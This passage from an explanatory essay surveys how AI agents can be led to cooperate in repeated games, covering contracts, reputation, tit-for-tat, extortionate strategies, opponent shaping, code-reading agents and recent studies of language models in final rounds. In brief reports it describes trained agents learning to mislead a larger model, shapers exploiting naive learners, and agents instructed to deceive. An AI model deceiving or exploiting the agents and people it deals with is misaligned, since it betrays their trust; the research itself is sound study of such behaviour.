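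Agents don't have to reconstruct these histories themselves. A platform that sees every exchange can store a one-bit label for each agent, good or bad, and update it after each exchange based on both agents' labels and moves. The platform then decides what counts as bad behaviour, whereas agents that see the full record can judge for themselves. Tewolde and colleagues show that cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium when agents see only their partners' past moves, but it then relies on threats that agents might not want to carry out.

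### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues cover repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in a single theorem. It applies to any game that has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. Under each mechanism, the players can obtain the preferred outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, δ must be high enough, and the reputation system must record whom each agent played.

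In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection and the better outcome is mutual cooperation. The proof gives the players a plan that leads to cooperation and has them return to defection if anyone departs from it:

| Mechanism | The plan | If an agent departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| repetition | cooperate in every round | both defect from then on |
| reputation | cooperate with good partners | future partners defect on it |
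| mediator | approve one particular mediator and delegate to it | the mediator defects for the agents that delegated |
| contract | approve and accept one particular contract, then cooperate | without the contract, all defect; under it, a lone defector pays |

Under the contract in the proof, each agent that cooperates collects a sum M from every other player. If everyone cooperates, these payments cancel out. M only has to be larger than anything an agent could gain by changing its move. The payoffs in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game span three points, so an M of 4 is enough, and a lone defector would finish with −1. This penalty is harsher than necessary, but the same formula works for any game and any number of players.

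Tewolde and colleagues list three common rule changes that still leave defection dominant: letting agents talk without committing themselves, letting one agent commit to a move in advance, and having a third party recommend moves. None of these changes what an agent gains by defecting once the others have chosen their moves.

The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, and universal defection remains one under all four mechanisms. A contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it, so an agent that expects the others to reject it gains nothing by accepting. Once the contract is in force, cooperation is the dominant strategy, so universal defection can persist only if some agent rejects the contract. A platform can prevent this by making acceptance a condition of entry. Agents could still stay away, but those that joined would have no reason to defect.

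### Enforcement and identity

Someone has to apply all these rules. Jackson and Wilkie assume that promises are binding, and mention reputation, legal action and a bond held by a third party as ways to enforce them. A bond is the easiest of these to automate. For the contract with a payment of 1.5 points, each agent would deposit 1.5 points before the exchange and get them back unless it defected alone.

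The harder task is to tell who defected. Suppose a referee misreads each agent's move with probability e, and the contract makes an agent pay x if the referee thinks it defected alone. Two cooperators are equally likely to pay each other by mistake, so on average they lose nothing. A lone defector pays (1 − 2e)x on average, because the referee sometimes misses the defection or blames the victim. Cooperation is therefore dominant if

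(1 − 2e)x > 1.

The payment has to exceed 1 point if the referee is always right, 1.25 points if it is wrong 10% of the time, and 2 points if it is wrong 25% of the time. No payment is large enough if the referee is wrong half the time. Larger payments can make up for a less accurate referee, but honest agents then lose more in the rounds when it gets their moves wrong.

A bond works even if nobody knows who owns an agent, because the referee already holds the money. A reputation system doesn't require agents to have money, but it fails if they can escape a bad record by taking a new name. Legal action must be brought against a person or company.

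Alan Chan and colleagues propose ways to supply these missing pieces in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They define "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with one another and with the world. Some proposals concern identity, such as linking an agent to a person or company accountable for it and certifying claims about how it behaves. Others include ways for agents to make binding commitments, channels for reporting incidents, and tools for undoing an agent's actions.

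Linking agents to their owners would help with several of the rules in this section. If the platform attached the good or bad label to the owner instead of the agent, an owner whose agent defected could not clear the record by launching a new one. A court could also make the owner pay for losses larger than the bond. But the platform would have to treat all of an owner's agents alike, so one faulty program could drive partners away from the others. Owners would also lose some privacy, since anyone who could read the records would learn whom their agents had dealt with.

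## The case for building agents that others do best to cooperate with

An agent designer can decide only how one program behaves, and cannot write a contract into the platform or keep its records. Axelrod's tournaments gave an early indication of how much one program's behavior can achieve. He invited researchers to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and had every program play every other. The first tournament had 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random, and each game lasted 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, Anatol Rapoport's entry, won with an average of 504 points per game, compared with the 600 each program would score if both always cooperated. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries. Tit-for-tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first.

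In his 1984 book, Axelrod drew four pieces of advice for participants:

- Don't be envious.
- Don't be the first to defect.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection.
- Don't be too clever.

Envy is a mistake because a player can do well without beating its partner. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments on total points, even though it never outscores its partner in a game, since it defects only after the partner has. Some programs failed because they were too clever. They modelled their opponents in such elaborate ways that their moves seemed random to other players, and a partner that sees no link between its own moves and the replies has no reason to cooperate.

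Tournament results also depend on who enters. Axelrod found that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited its slowness to retaliate.

### The best reply to tit-for-tat

If the game is likely enough to continue, an opponent that knows it is facing tit-for-tat can do no better than cooperate in every round. This holds no matter which other strategies are in the field.

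Suppose A plays tit-for-tat. A's next move depends only on B's last one, so B needs to remember only whether it has just cooperated or defected. Some best reply therefore always responds in the same way to each of those two situations, which leaves three patterns to compare:

| B's pattern | B's payoffs | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | R, R, R, R … | R/(1 − δ) |
| always defect | T, P, P, P … | T + δP/(1 − δ) |
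| defect and cooperate in turn | T, S, T, S … | (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) |

B gains nothing by always defecting if δ is at least the grim-trigger threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), and nothing by alternating between defection and cooperation if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). Constant cooperation is therefore a best reply when δ is at least the larger of these two thresholds. With Axelrod's payoffs, the larger threshold is 2/3, so the game must last at least three rounds on average.

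The result assumes that B cares about later rounds and either knows A's strategy or can learn it. Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate in every round if neither makes a mistake.

### Errors and forgiveness

One lost packet can make two tit-for-tat agents take turns retaliating. With Axelrod's payoffs, each then averages 2.5 points a round. A second error may restore cooperation or push both agents into permanent defection. If every move has the same small chance of being flipped, the pair spends a quarter of a long game in each of the four possible outcomes, however small that chance is. Each agent then averages 2.25 points a round, or zero in the packet game.

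Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by forgiving some defections. It cooperates after a defection with probability g. The designer has to choose g carefully, because forgiveness also helps cheats. In a long game, a partner that defects once gains T − R and then loses R − S with probability 1 − g. A partner that always defects earns gT + (1 − g)P per round. Neither gains by cheating if g is no more than the smaller of

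1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the limit is 1/3. At that limit, an error leads to two further defections on average before one agent forgives the other. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, each agent averages about 2.97 points instead of 2.25. The limit is lower in short games, falling to 1/6 when δ is 0.8.

Forgiving defections at random is safer than forgiving them by a fixed rule. A program that defects every other round against tit-for-two-tats is never punished and averages 4 points a round. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so a program cannot predict which of its defections will go unpunished.

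An agent can also show contrition by accepting one retaliation for its own mistake without hitting back. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod reported in 1995 that both generosity and contrition helped reciprocal strategies cope with noise. But contrition requires an agent to know it made the mistake, and a sender may never learn that the network dropped its packet.

### Leading a learner

An opponent may not know A's strategy at the start but may learn how A responds. Michael Littman and Peter Stone used this idea in *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* (2001). Many learning agents are followers, meaning they observe the other player and move towards a best reply. A leader keeps to a rule while the follower adapts.

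Littman and Stone described two leaders, which they called Bully and Godfather. Bully makes the same move in every round, choosing the one that pays best once the follower has adapted. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players end up defecting, because the follower's best reply to any constant move is to defect, and Bully's best choice is then to defect too. Bully does better in chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each driver earns 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. Bully goes straight, and the follower learns to swerve because earning 1 is better than earning 0.

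Godfather resembles tit-for-tat. It picks an outcome that gives both players more than they could secure alone, plays its own part in that outcome, and punishes an opponent that doesn't play the other part. The opponent must have enough memory to connect the punishment with its own earlier move. A learner that only compares its average payoffs from cooperating and defecting may learn to defect, because those averages don't link its defections to the retaliation they cause.

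Leadership can fail when both agents lead. Two Bullies playing chicken crash in every round. Two Godfathers can punish each other if they aim for different outcomes. For example, each may expect the other to send a useful packet every round while sending one itself only every other round. A designer who expects to meet other leaders should pick a target they are likely to pick too, such as both agents cooperating in every round.

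### Fixing the relation between two payoffs

William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). A leader using one controls more than the opponent's incentives, because the strategy forces a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs whatever the opponent does.

These strategies remember only the last round, and cooperate with a fixed probability after each of its four possible outcomes. Suppose A wants its average gain over mutual defection to be three times B's, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

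| Last round | A's payoff | B's payoff | (A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1) | Chance that A cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 |
| only A cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 |
| only B cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column equals the fourth column divided by 26, plus 1 if A has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. The fourth column is therefore proportional to the expected change in A's cooperation from one round to the next. A's cooperation cannot rise or fall forever, so over a long game these changes, and therefore the fourth column, must average zero. This means that A's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as B's does. B cannot alter this relation, even if it remembers the whole game.

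More generally, an extortionate strategy enforces

A's average − P = χ × (B's average − P),

where χ is greater than 1. B's best reply is to cooperate in every round. When χ is 3, B then averages 1.91 points and A averages 3.73. Cooperation is B's best choice, but A takes most of the gain.

A generous zero-determinant strategy measures both payoffs from mutual cooperation instead:

R − A's average = χ × (R − B's average).

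Whenever the pair falls short of full cooperation, A now bears the larger loss. If χ is 3, A can enforce this by cooperating with probabilities of 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11 after the four outcomes in the table. B does best by always cooperating, which earns it an average of 3 points. It cannot average more, because A would then also average more than 3, and together they cannot average more than 6. If B always defects, it averages 2.23 and A averages only 0.69, so A can give up many points to maintain the incentive to cooperate.

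The two relations together determine what happens when such agents meet, again with χ at 3:

| A | B | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| extortionate | extortionate | 1 | 1 |
| extortionate | generous | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| generous | generous | 3 | 3 |

Extortion by player A works only if its opponent, B, adapts to it. If B recognises the strategy, it can refuse to cooperate until A offers better terms. Refusal loses B 0.91 points a round and A 2.73, so A has more to lose from a standoff. When Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin added zero-determinant strategies to a rerun of Axelrod's tournament in 2012, a generous one got the highest total score. The relation that these strategies enforce between the players' scores is exact only if the game goes on forever and players value later rounds as much as earlier ones.

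### Learning the opponent's strategy

An agent can also take the follower's role and try to learn the other program's strategy. Yishay Mor, Claudia Goldman and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied this in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (1995). They found that even when the opponent is a finite automaton whose strategy never changes, the time needed to learn it can grow exponentially with the automaton's size.

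Even a small automaton can be hard to learn. Suppose agent B is an automaton that defects until agent A plays one particular sequence of 20 moves, and cooperates from then on. B needs only about 20 states, but A may have to try up to a million sequences. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein defined a class of simpler automata that an agent can learn in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the automaton's size. Once A has a complete model of B, it can search for the cycle of moves with the highest payoff.

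To build that model, A has to make moves that may turn out to be costly. Unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all behave identically as long as A cooperates, so A can tell them apart only by defecting. Suppose A defects once, cooperates until B's replies show which program it is, and then plays the best reply. With δ at 0.8 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A would earn 15 points by simply cooperating throughout. The test changes that total as follows:

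| B's program | A's total if it tests B | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | 23.4 | +8.4 |
| tit-for-tat | 14.6 | −0.4 |
| grim trigger | 7.6 | −7.4 |

A loses almost nothing by testing tit-for-tat, while testing grim trigger ruins the rest of the game for both agents. This danger won't always deter opponents from experimenting. If A thinks that B is either grim trigger or an unconditional cooperator, the test is worth the risk unless grim trigger is more than about 53% likely. An agent that will meet learners should therefore forgive, so that they can find out how it responds and still return to cooperation.

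The method fails when both agents are learning. Each models the other's strategy as fixed, but that strategy changes as the other learns, so both models go out of date.

### Shaping how the opponent learns

If the opponent's strategy is going to change anyway, an agent can try to influence how it changes. This is called opponent shaping. It began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018.

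A simplified version of the packet game shows the problem they addressed. Suppose B sends a useful packet with probability y in each round. After receiving one, A sends a useful packet back with probability q, and otherwise it sends an empty one. In a long game, the average payoffs per round are

V_A = 3y − qy − 1 and V_B = 3qy − y − 1.

A naive learner adjusts its own probability to raise its payoff, as if the other player's strategy were fixed. The slope of A's payoff is −y, so A reciprocates less and less. The slope of B's payoff is 3q − 1, so B cooperates more while q is above 1/3 and less once q falls below it, and both agents end up defecting.

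LOLA makes A anticipate B's next learning step. If η is the size of that step, A adjusts q in the direction

∂V_A/∂q + η × (∂V_A/∂y) × (∂²V_B/∂q∂y).

The first term is the naive one. The second, the shaping term, is A's gain from B cooperating more, multiplied by how strongly A's reciprocity pushes B to cooperate. In this example it equals η × (3 − q) × 3. With q = y = 1/2 and η = 0.1, the naive term is −0.5 and the shaping term is 0.75. Their sum is positive, so A reciprocates more, and B learns to cooperate.

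The same formula can also lead A to exploit B. If B already cooperates in every round, the naive term falls to −1 and the sum becomes −0.25. A then starts to reciprocate less, because B needs less encouragement to cooperate.

Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat when they played each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists several weaknesses in LOLA: it assumes that an agent knows its opponent's learning rule, relies on derivatives that are hard to estimate accurately, and looks only one learning step ahead. A 2022 method called M-FOS removed the one-step limit by treating each complete game as one move in a longer game, in which the opponent learns between moves. For simple games like the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS still has to see the opponent's strategy.

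A more recent method learns the learning rule itself. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that sets how an agent changes its strategy after each match. Once trained, the network takes as input only the agent's own payoff table and the moves and payoffs from its own matches. When an agent using this network played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, by the end the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. When two copies of the agent played each other, they reached 99.8% cooperation.

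The agent's changing behaviour caused the naive learner to cooperate. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. In a tournament against earlier shaping methods, the agent lost six of its eight pairings in the prisoner's dilemma but had the highest average score, much as tit-for-tat did in Axelrod's tournaments.

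Copies cooperated partly because Lee and colleagues gave both the average of their two payoffs whenever they played each other in training, which left an agent no reason to exploit its copy. Agents from separate training runs also cooperated, but they had all trained under the same rule. Different kinds of shaper did less well together. In chicken, two earlier methods went straight and the new agent refused to swerve against them, so they mostly crashed. The method also failed to shape opponents in a more complex game where players collect coins on a grid.

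### When two extorters meet

Shapers learn to extort naive learners because doing so earns them more reward, but two shapers may still end up cooperating with each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in small sequence models, networks that choose each move based on the game's history.

An agent trained against opponents with randomly chosen strategies learned to identify an opponent during a 100-round game and switch to a best reply. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative.

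Press and Dyson's extorters end up defecting against each other because their strategies are fixed. The agents Weis and colleagues trained kept adapting, within and between games, so each could yield to the other's pressure.

Agents learned to cooperate in a single stage of training, in which each played half its games against another learner and half against random strategies, without being told which was which. They learned to defect if they trained only against another learner, or if they knew at the start of each game which kind of opponent they faced. Designers therefore need to train agents against varied partners, though the result also depends on the opponent having had similar training.

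### Shaping language models

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needs less computation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) adapted that method to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

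The method changes how training rewards each move. A move's advantage is the amount by which it does better than the agent's usual play in that situation. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage to the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage with

A's advantage now + βγ × (B's advantage now) × (sum of A's past advantages, with recent ones counting most).

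Here β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, which is below 1, is the discount factor. Piche and colleagues used 0.5 and 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a move has an advantage of −0.5 for A and +2 for B. If A's advantage in the previous round was +1, the extra term is 0.81 and the total is 0.31, so training makes the helpful move more likely. If A's previous advantage was −1, the total is −1.31 and training makes the move less likely. The agent learns to help a partner when its own past advantages have been positive and to stop when they have been negative.

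Piche and colleagues first trained several families of language models without the extra term, and all of them learned to play greedily. They then added the term and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the resulting agents averaged 2.96 points per round against each other, while agents trained without the term averaged 1. Against an opponent that always defected, the agents trained with the term lost only the first round.

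A harder test, Trust-and-Split, gives two agents ten coins to divide in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 to the other. Neither knows at first who values the coins more, so they have to exchange messages, which may be lies, before they submit their claims. Piche and colleagues' average scores show what an agent designer can expect:

| A's agent | B uses Advantage Alignment | B is greedy |
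|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| greedy | 30.0 | 27.5 |

Each kind of agent is the best choice against an opponent of the same kind. On these averages, Advantage Alignment is the better choice if more than about one opponent in ten also uses it. Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, and the new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, instead learned to mislead that model about which of them valued the coins more.

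Tewolde and colleagues point out that training a model to cooperate works only if its provider or user chooses to do so. These scores give an owner a selfish reason to make that choice, but the reason disappears if most opponents always cooperate. Against agents that Piche and colleagues had trained to maximise the combined score, a greedy agent earned 50.6, more than the 44.9 earned by an Advantage Alignment agent.

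The training is also unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down. Lee and colleagues left the original small-network version out of their tournament because it failed their reproduction test. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, so a designer needs a training partner whose payoffs they can see, although the finished agent doesn't need this information.

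Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether a shaper could exploit its opponent, using an even smaller model, gemma-2-2b-it. The shaper played five games of 20 rounds before each of its own updates, while its opponent updated after every game, so the shaper could learn how its moves affected the opponent's training. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma and the opponent averaged 0.10, whereas two naive learners earned 1 each. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, the pair cooperated in every run. Shaping thus led to exploitation or cooperation depending on the payoffs the designer chose. The researchers did not test two such shapers against each other.

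### Agents that read each other's code

All these methods require repeated play. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that agents can cooperate even in a single round if each can read the other's program before choosing a move. Suppose both owners submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If one owner switches to a different program, the other owner's program defects, so the owner who switched gets at most P instead of R. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

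The rule is fragile because it compares the text of the programs. Two programs that behave identically will defect on each other if one has an extra space. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs, and a defector cannot exploit a FairBot. But Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that this works only for programs written in a special logical language, and that in a 2013 tournament for ordinary programs, the top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

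Simulation is more practical, although it can go on forever if A simulates B while B simulates A. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld solved this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. If ε is 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. When two such programs meet, the last one in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time.

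Language models may make it possible to predict what a program will do by reading its ordinary code instead of proving theorems about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

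An agent needs to know more than this before it cooperates. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all pass the same test, but the best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect. The agent also has to predict how a program responds to defection and to the agent's own code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs that could read each other's code. In each of ten stages, a pair of agents played ten rounds with their programs, saw the results and each other's code, and rewrote their own. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage. The agents then moved towards simple strategies that respond to past moves, like tit-for-tat. Under replicator dynamics, a population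 of only honest agents was stable, but so was a population of only deceptive agents. In a version of the coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over the population.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had each program play ten rounds, so they did not test whether code alone can sustain cooperation when there are no earlier rounds to respond to. Glass came closer with a game in which one player decides whether to share a sum with the other or keep it all, after a language model has read both players' written strategies. Each of the nine strategies played against the other eight and a copy of itself. Mirror, which shares only with players that would share with it, won. The strategies of always sharing and always keeping finished last.

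When two Mirrors meet, they can either both share or both keep the money and still follow their instructions. The model that judged the game, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing, and two other models agreed with at least 96% of its decisions across the tournament. The strategies didn't guarantee that choice, so a more suspicious judge could have made both players keep the money. An agent designer could remove this ambiguity with a rule, such as sharing whenever both outcomes are consistent with the instructions.

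Glass's judge also ran each strategy exactly as written. On an open network, an owner could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. To condition their moves on each other's code, agents therefore depend on a system designer who can certify that the published program is the one making the moves.

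## Do present agents have the limits the theorems assume?

Limited memory or computing time protects cooperation only if agents cannot identify the last round. Language-model agents seldom have to work this out, because the software that writes a new prompt for each move often includes the history of the game and the current round number. An agent given this information does not need to store a counter, as it would in Neyman's model, or lose a tick by checking one, as it would in Mor and Rosenschein's Theorem 4.

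Agents might also know which round is the last and cooperate anyway. The theorems would not explain this cooperation, because they describe players that would defect in the last round if they could identify it. To learn whether the theorems apply, researchers have to test both whether models can identify the last round and whether they defect when they do.

### Ten rounds with a known end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials with almost 827,000 decisions. Ten of the games concerned cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the full history, the current round number and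 the total number of rounds, and labelled the options with neutral letters.

Average cooperation in these ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models also differed in how they treated the last round:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
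| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games through round 9 and in none of its 61 games in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round of such games at 10% to 20%.

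Claude Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in round 10 is close to what an agent that ignored the ending would produce. The nine frontier models, which include every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy. Some of those strategies always defect or move at random, so the 43% of cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 defected were not all against cooperative partners. Even a tit-for-tat player would cooperate in round 10 with only about two-thirds of the 13 strategies used in the prisoner's dilemma, because it would be retaliating against the others. Over the whole game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection.

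Its cooperation fell from 72% in round 7 to 56% in round 9, so it may have started reacting to the ending early. We can't tell from the published averages, because they combine different games and opponents. In one of the ten games, players decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, and defection isn't a dominant choice.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, since their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But the study could not rule out that they simply tend not to use backward induction. Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to players in the theory of Kreps and his co-authors, who build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it at the end. More simply, the models may be playing the best reply to tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

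Defecting only in the last round is the first step of backward induction. If both agents do this in a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each earns 28 points instead of 30, so the designer loses little. But an agent that expects the other to defect in round 10 gains by defecting in round 9, and further training could teach it to do so. When Piche and colleagues trained language models on a ten-round game without their extra term, the models ended up averaging the payoff for mutual defection.

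GPT-5 Nano's behaviour matches full backward induction, but an agent that treated each round as a separate game would behave the same way. A game with a random ending would help tell the two explanations apart, because it gives an agent that looks ahead a reason to cooperate.

### Known, random and hidden endings

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) compared games of known and unknown length. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B each played the prisoner's dilemma against all five models. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round, while the other four still cooperated throughout.

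Uncertainty about the opponent cannot explain why those four cooperated in the last round because, as Pal and colleagues point out, defecting in that round gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

A model can also react to the kind of ending a game has without taking into account which round is last. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed to the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens.

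The largest model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed length. But when the prompt identified the last round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at every randomness setting except one, which Teo treated as noise. Smaller models did not respond to either the ending rule or the last round. Human contributions in the same game fall by about 0.9 tokens per round, whereas the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose.

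Teo concludes that the largest model recalls a response suited to the type of game instead of working through its rounds. If so, last-round defection may appear only in models larger than those tested. That could explain why Gemini 3 Pro defected, but not why Claude Opus 4.6, also a frontier model, kept cooperating.

Pal and colleagues also varied the chance that the game would stop after each round, from 1% to 50%. They inferred each model's strategy by asking for its move 50 times after each possible outcome of the previous round. A shorter expected future should make an agent less willing to cooperate, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 clearly became less willing. Llama 3.3 70B chose grim trigger at every stopping chance. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium at 50%, because with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it requires δ to be at least 1/2.

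Claude Sonnet 4 always chose a strategy called Forgiver, which defects after being exploited but cooperates again after mutual defection. A partner that always defects against Forgiver alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point. This averages 3 points a round, the same as cooperating, but the 5 comes first, so defecting is the better reply if there is any chance that the game will stop. An agent that ignores the length of the game can therefore be cooperative and still give its partner a reason to defect.

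Hiding when the game ends seems to sustain cooperation, as the theory suggests. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) ran a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which the prompt gave the current round number but no hint of when the game would end. The players could also send each other non-binding messages. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round.

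In the first release of their paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared this cooperation with the prediction of backward induction. They have since withdrawn the comparison, because players who don't know when the game will end can't reason backward from its last round. They also found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and that their software had filled in fixed moves for the missing answers. The same problem could make a model that runs out of space while reasoning look like a committed cooperator or defector in any test of endgames.

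Last-round behaviour can also depend on how agents communicate. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports final-round decisions in the prisoner's dilemma by pairs of agents with selfish personalities, all running the older model DeepSeek-V3. They cooperated at least 88% of the time when they sent numerical messages, but only 18% of the time when they wrote in ordinary language. Neither memory nor speed explains that gap, so a high rate of last-round cooperation is weak evidence that a model cannot identify the last round.

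### How longer memory changes cooperation

In Neyman's model, more memory threatens cooperation because it helps a player count rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that more memory can reduce cooperation even when players don't know which round will be the last. They let seven AI models see between 0 and 80 past rounds in four games. The models knew that each game had a 99% chance of continuing after every round. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

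The prisoner's dilemma was mostly an exception. Five of the seven models cooperated almost 100% of the time at every history length from one round to 80. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 99% with one round to 36% with five and 21% with 80, and Mistral-7B's fell less, from 100% to 85%. Cooperation declined much more steeply in some other games. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see any history, but in the public goods game its cooperation dropped from 75% with two rounds of history to 4% with 80.

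The content of the history mattered more than its length. In a game about trust, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially even though the prompt covered as many rounds as before. Agents with long histories seem to cooperate less because old defections remain visible and keep leading to new ones.

Written reasoning often made this worse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of one game when it gave only its decision, but in just 7% of rounds when it first wrote out its reasoning. This was the game where reasoning made the most difference for that model. The kind of reasoning matters too. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples that focused on long-term consequences, and its cooperation with 80 rounds of history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending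 on the game. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

A cap on visible history can therefore help a system designer, though for a different reason from the one in Neyman's theorem. It hides old defections from agents while leaving them enough information to play tit-for-tat. Removing all history would go too far, since Gemma-3-12B cooperated in only 3% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it could see no past rounds, compared with 100% when it could see one.

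An agent designer has less reason to adopt such a memory cap alone. When Liu and colleagues paired an agent that had two rounds of history with one that had 80 in the trust game, the agent with the longer history cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout-17B. A designer who shortens only their own agent's memory may therefore leave it cooperating with a partner that does not reciprocate.

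### More capable models

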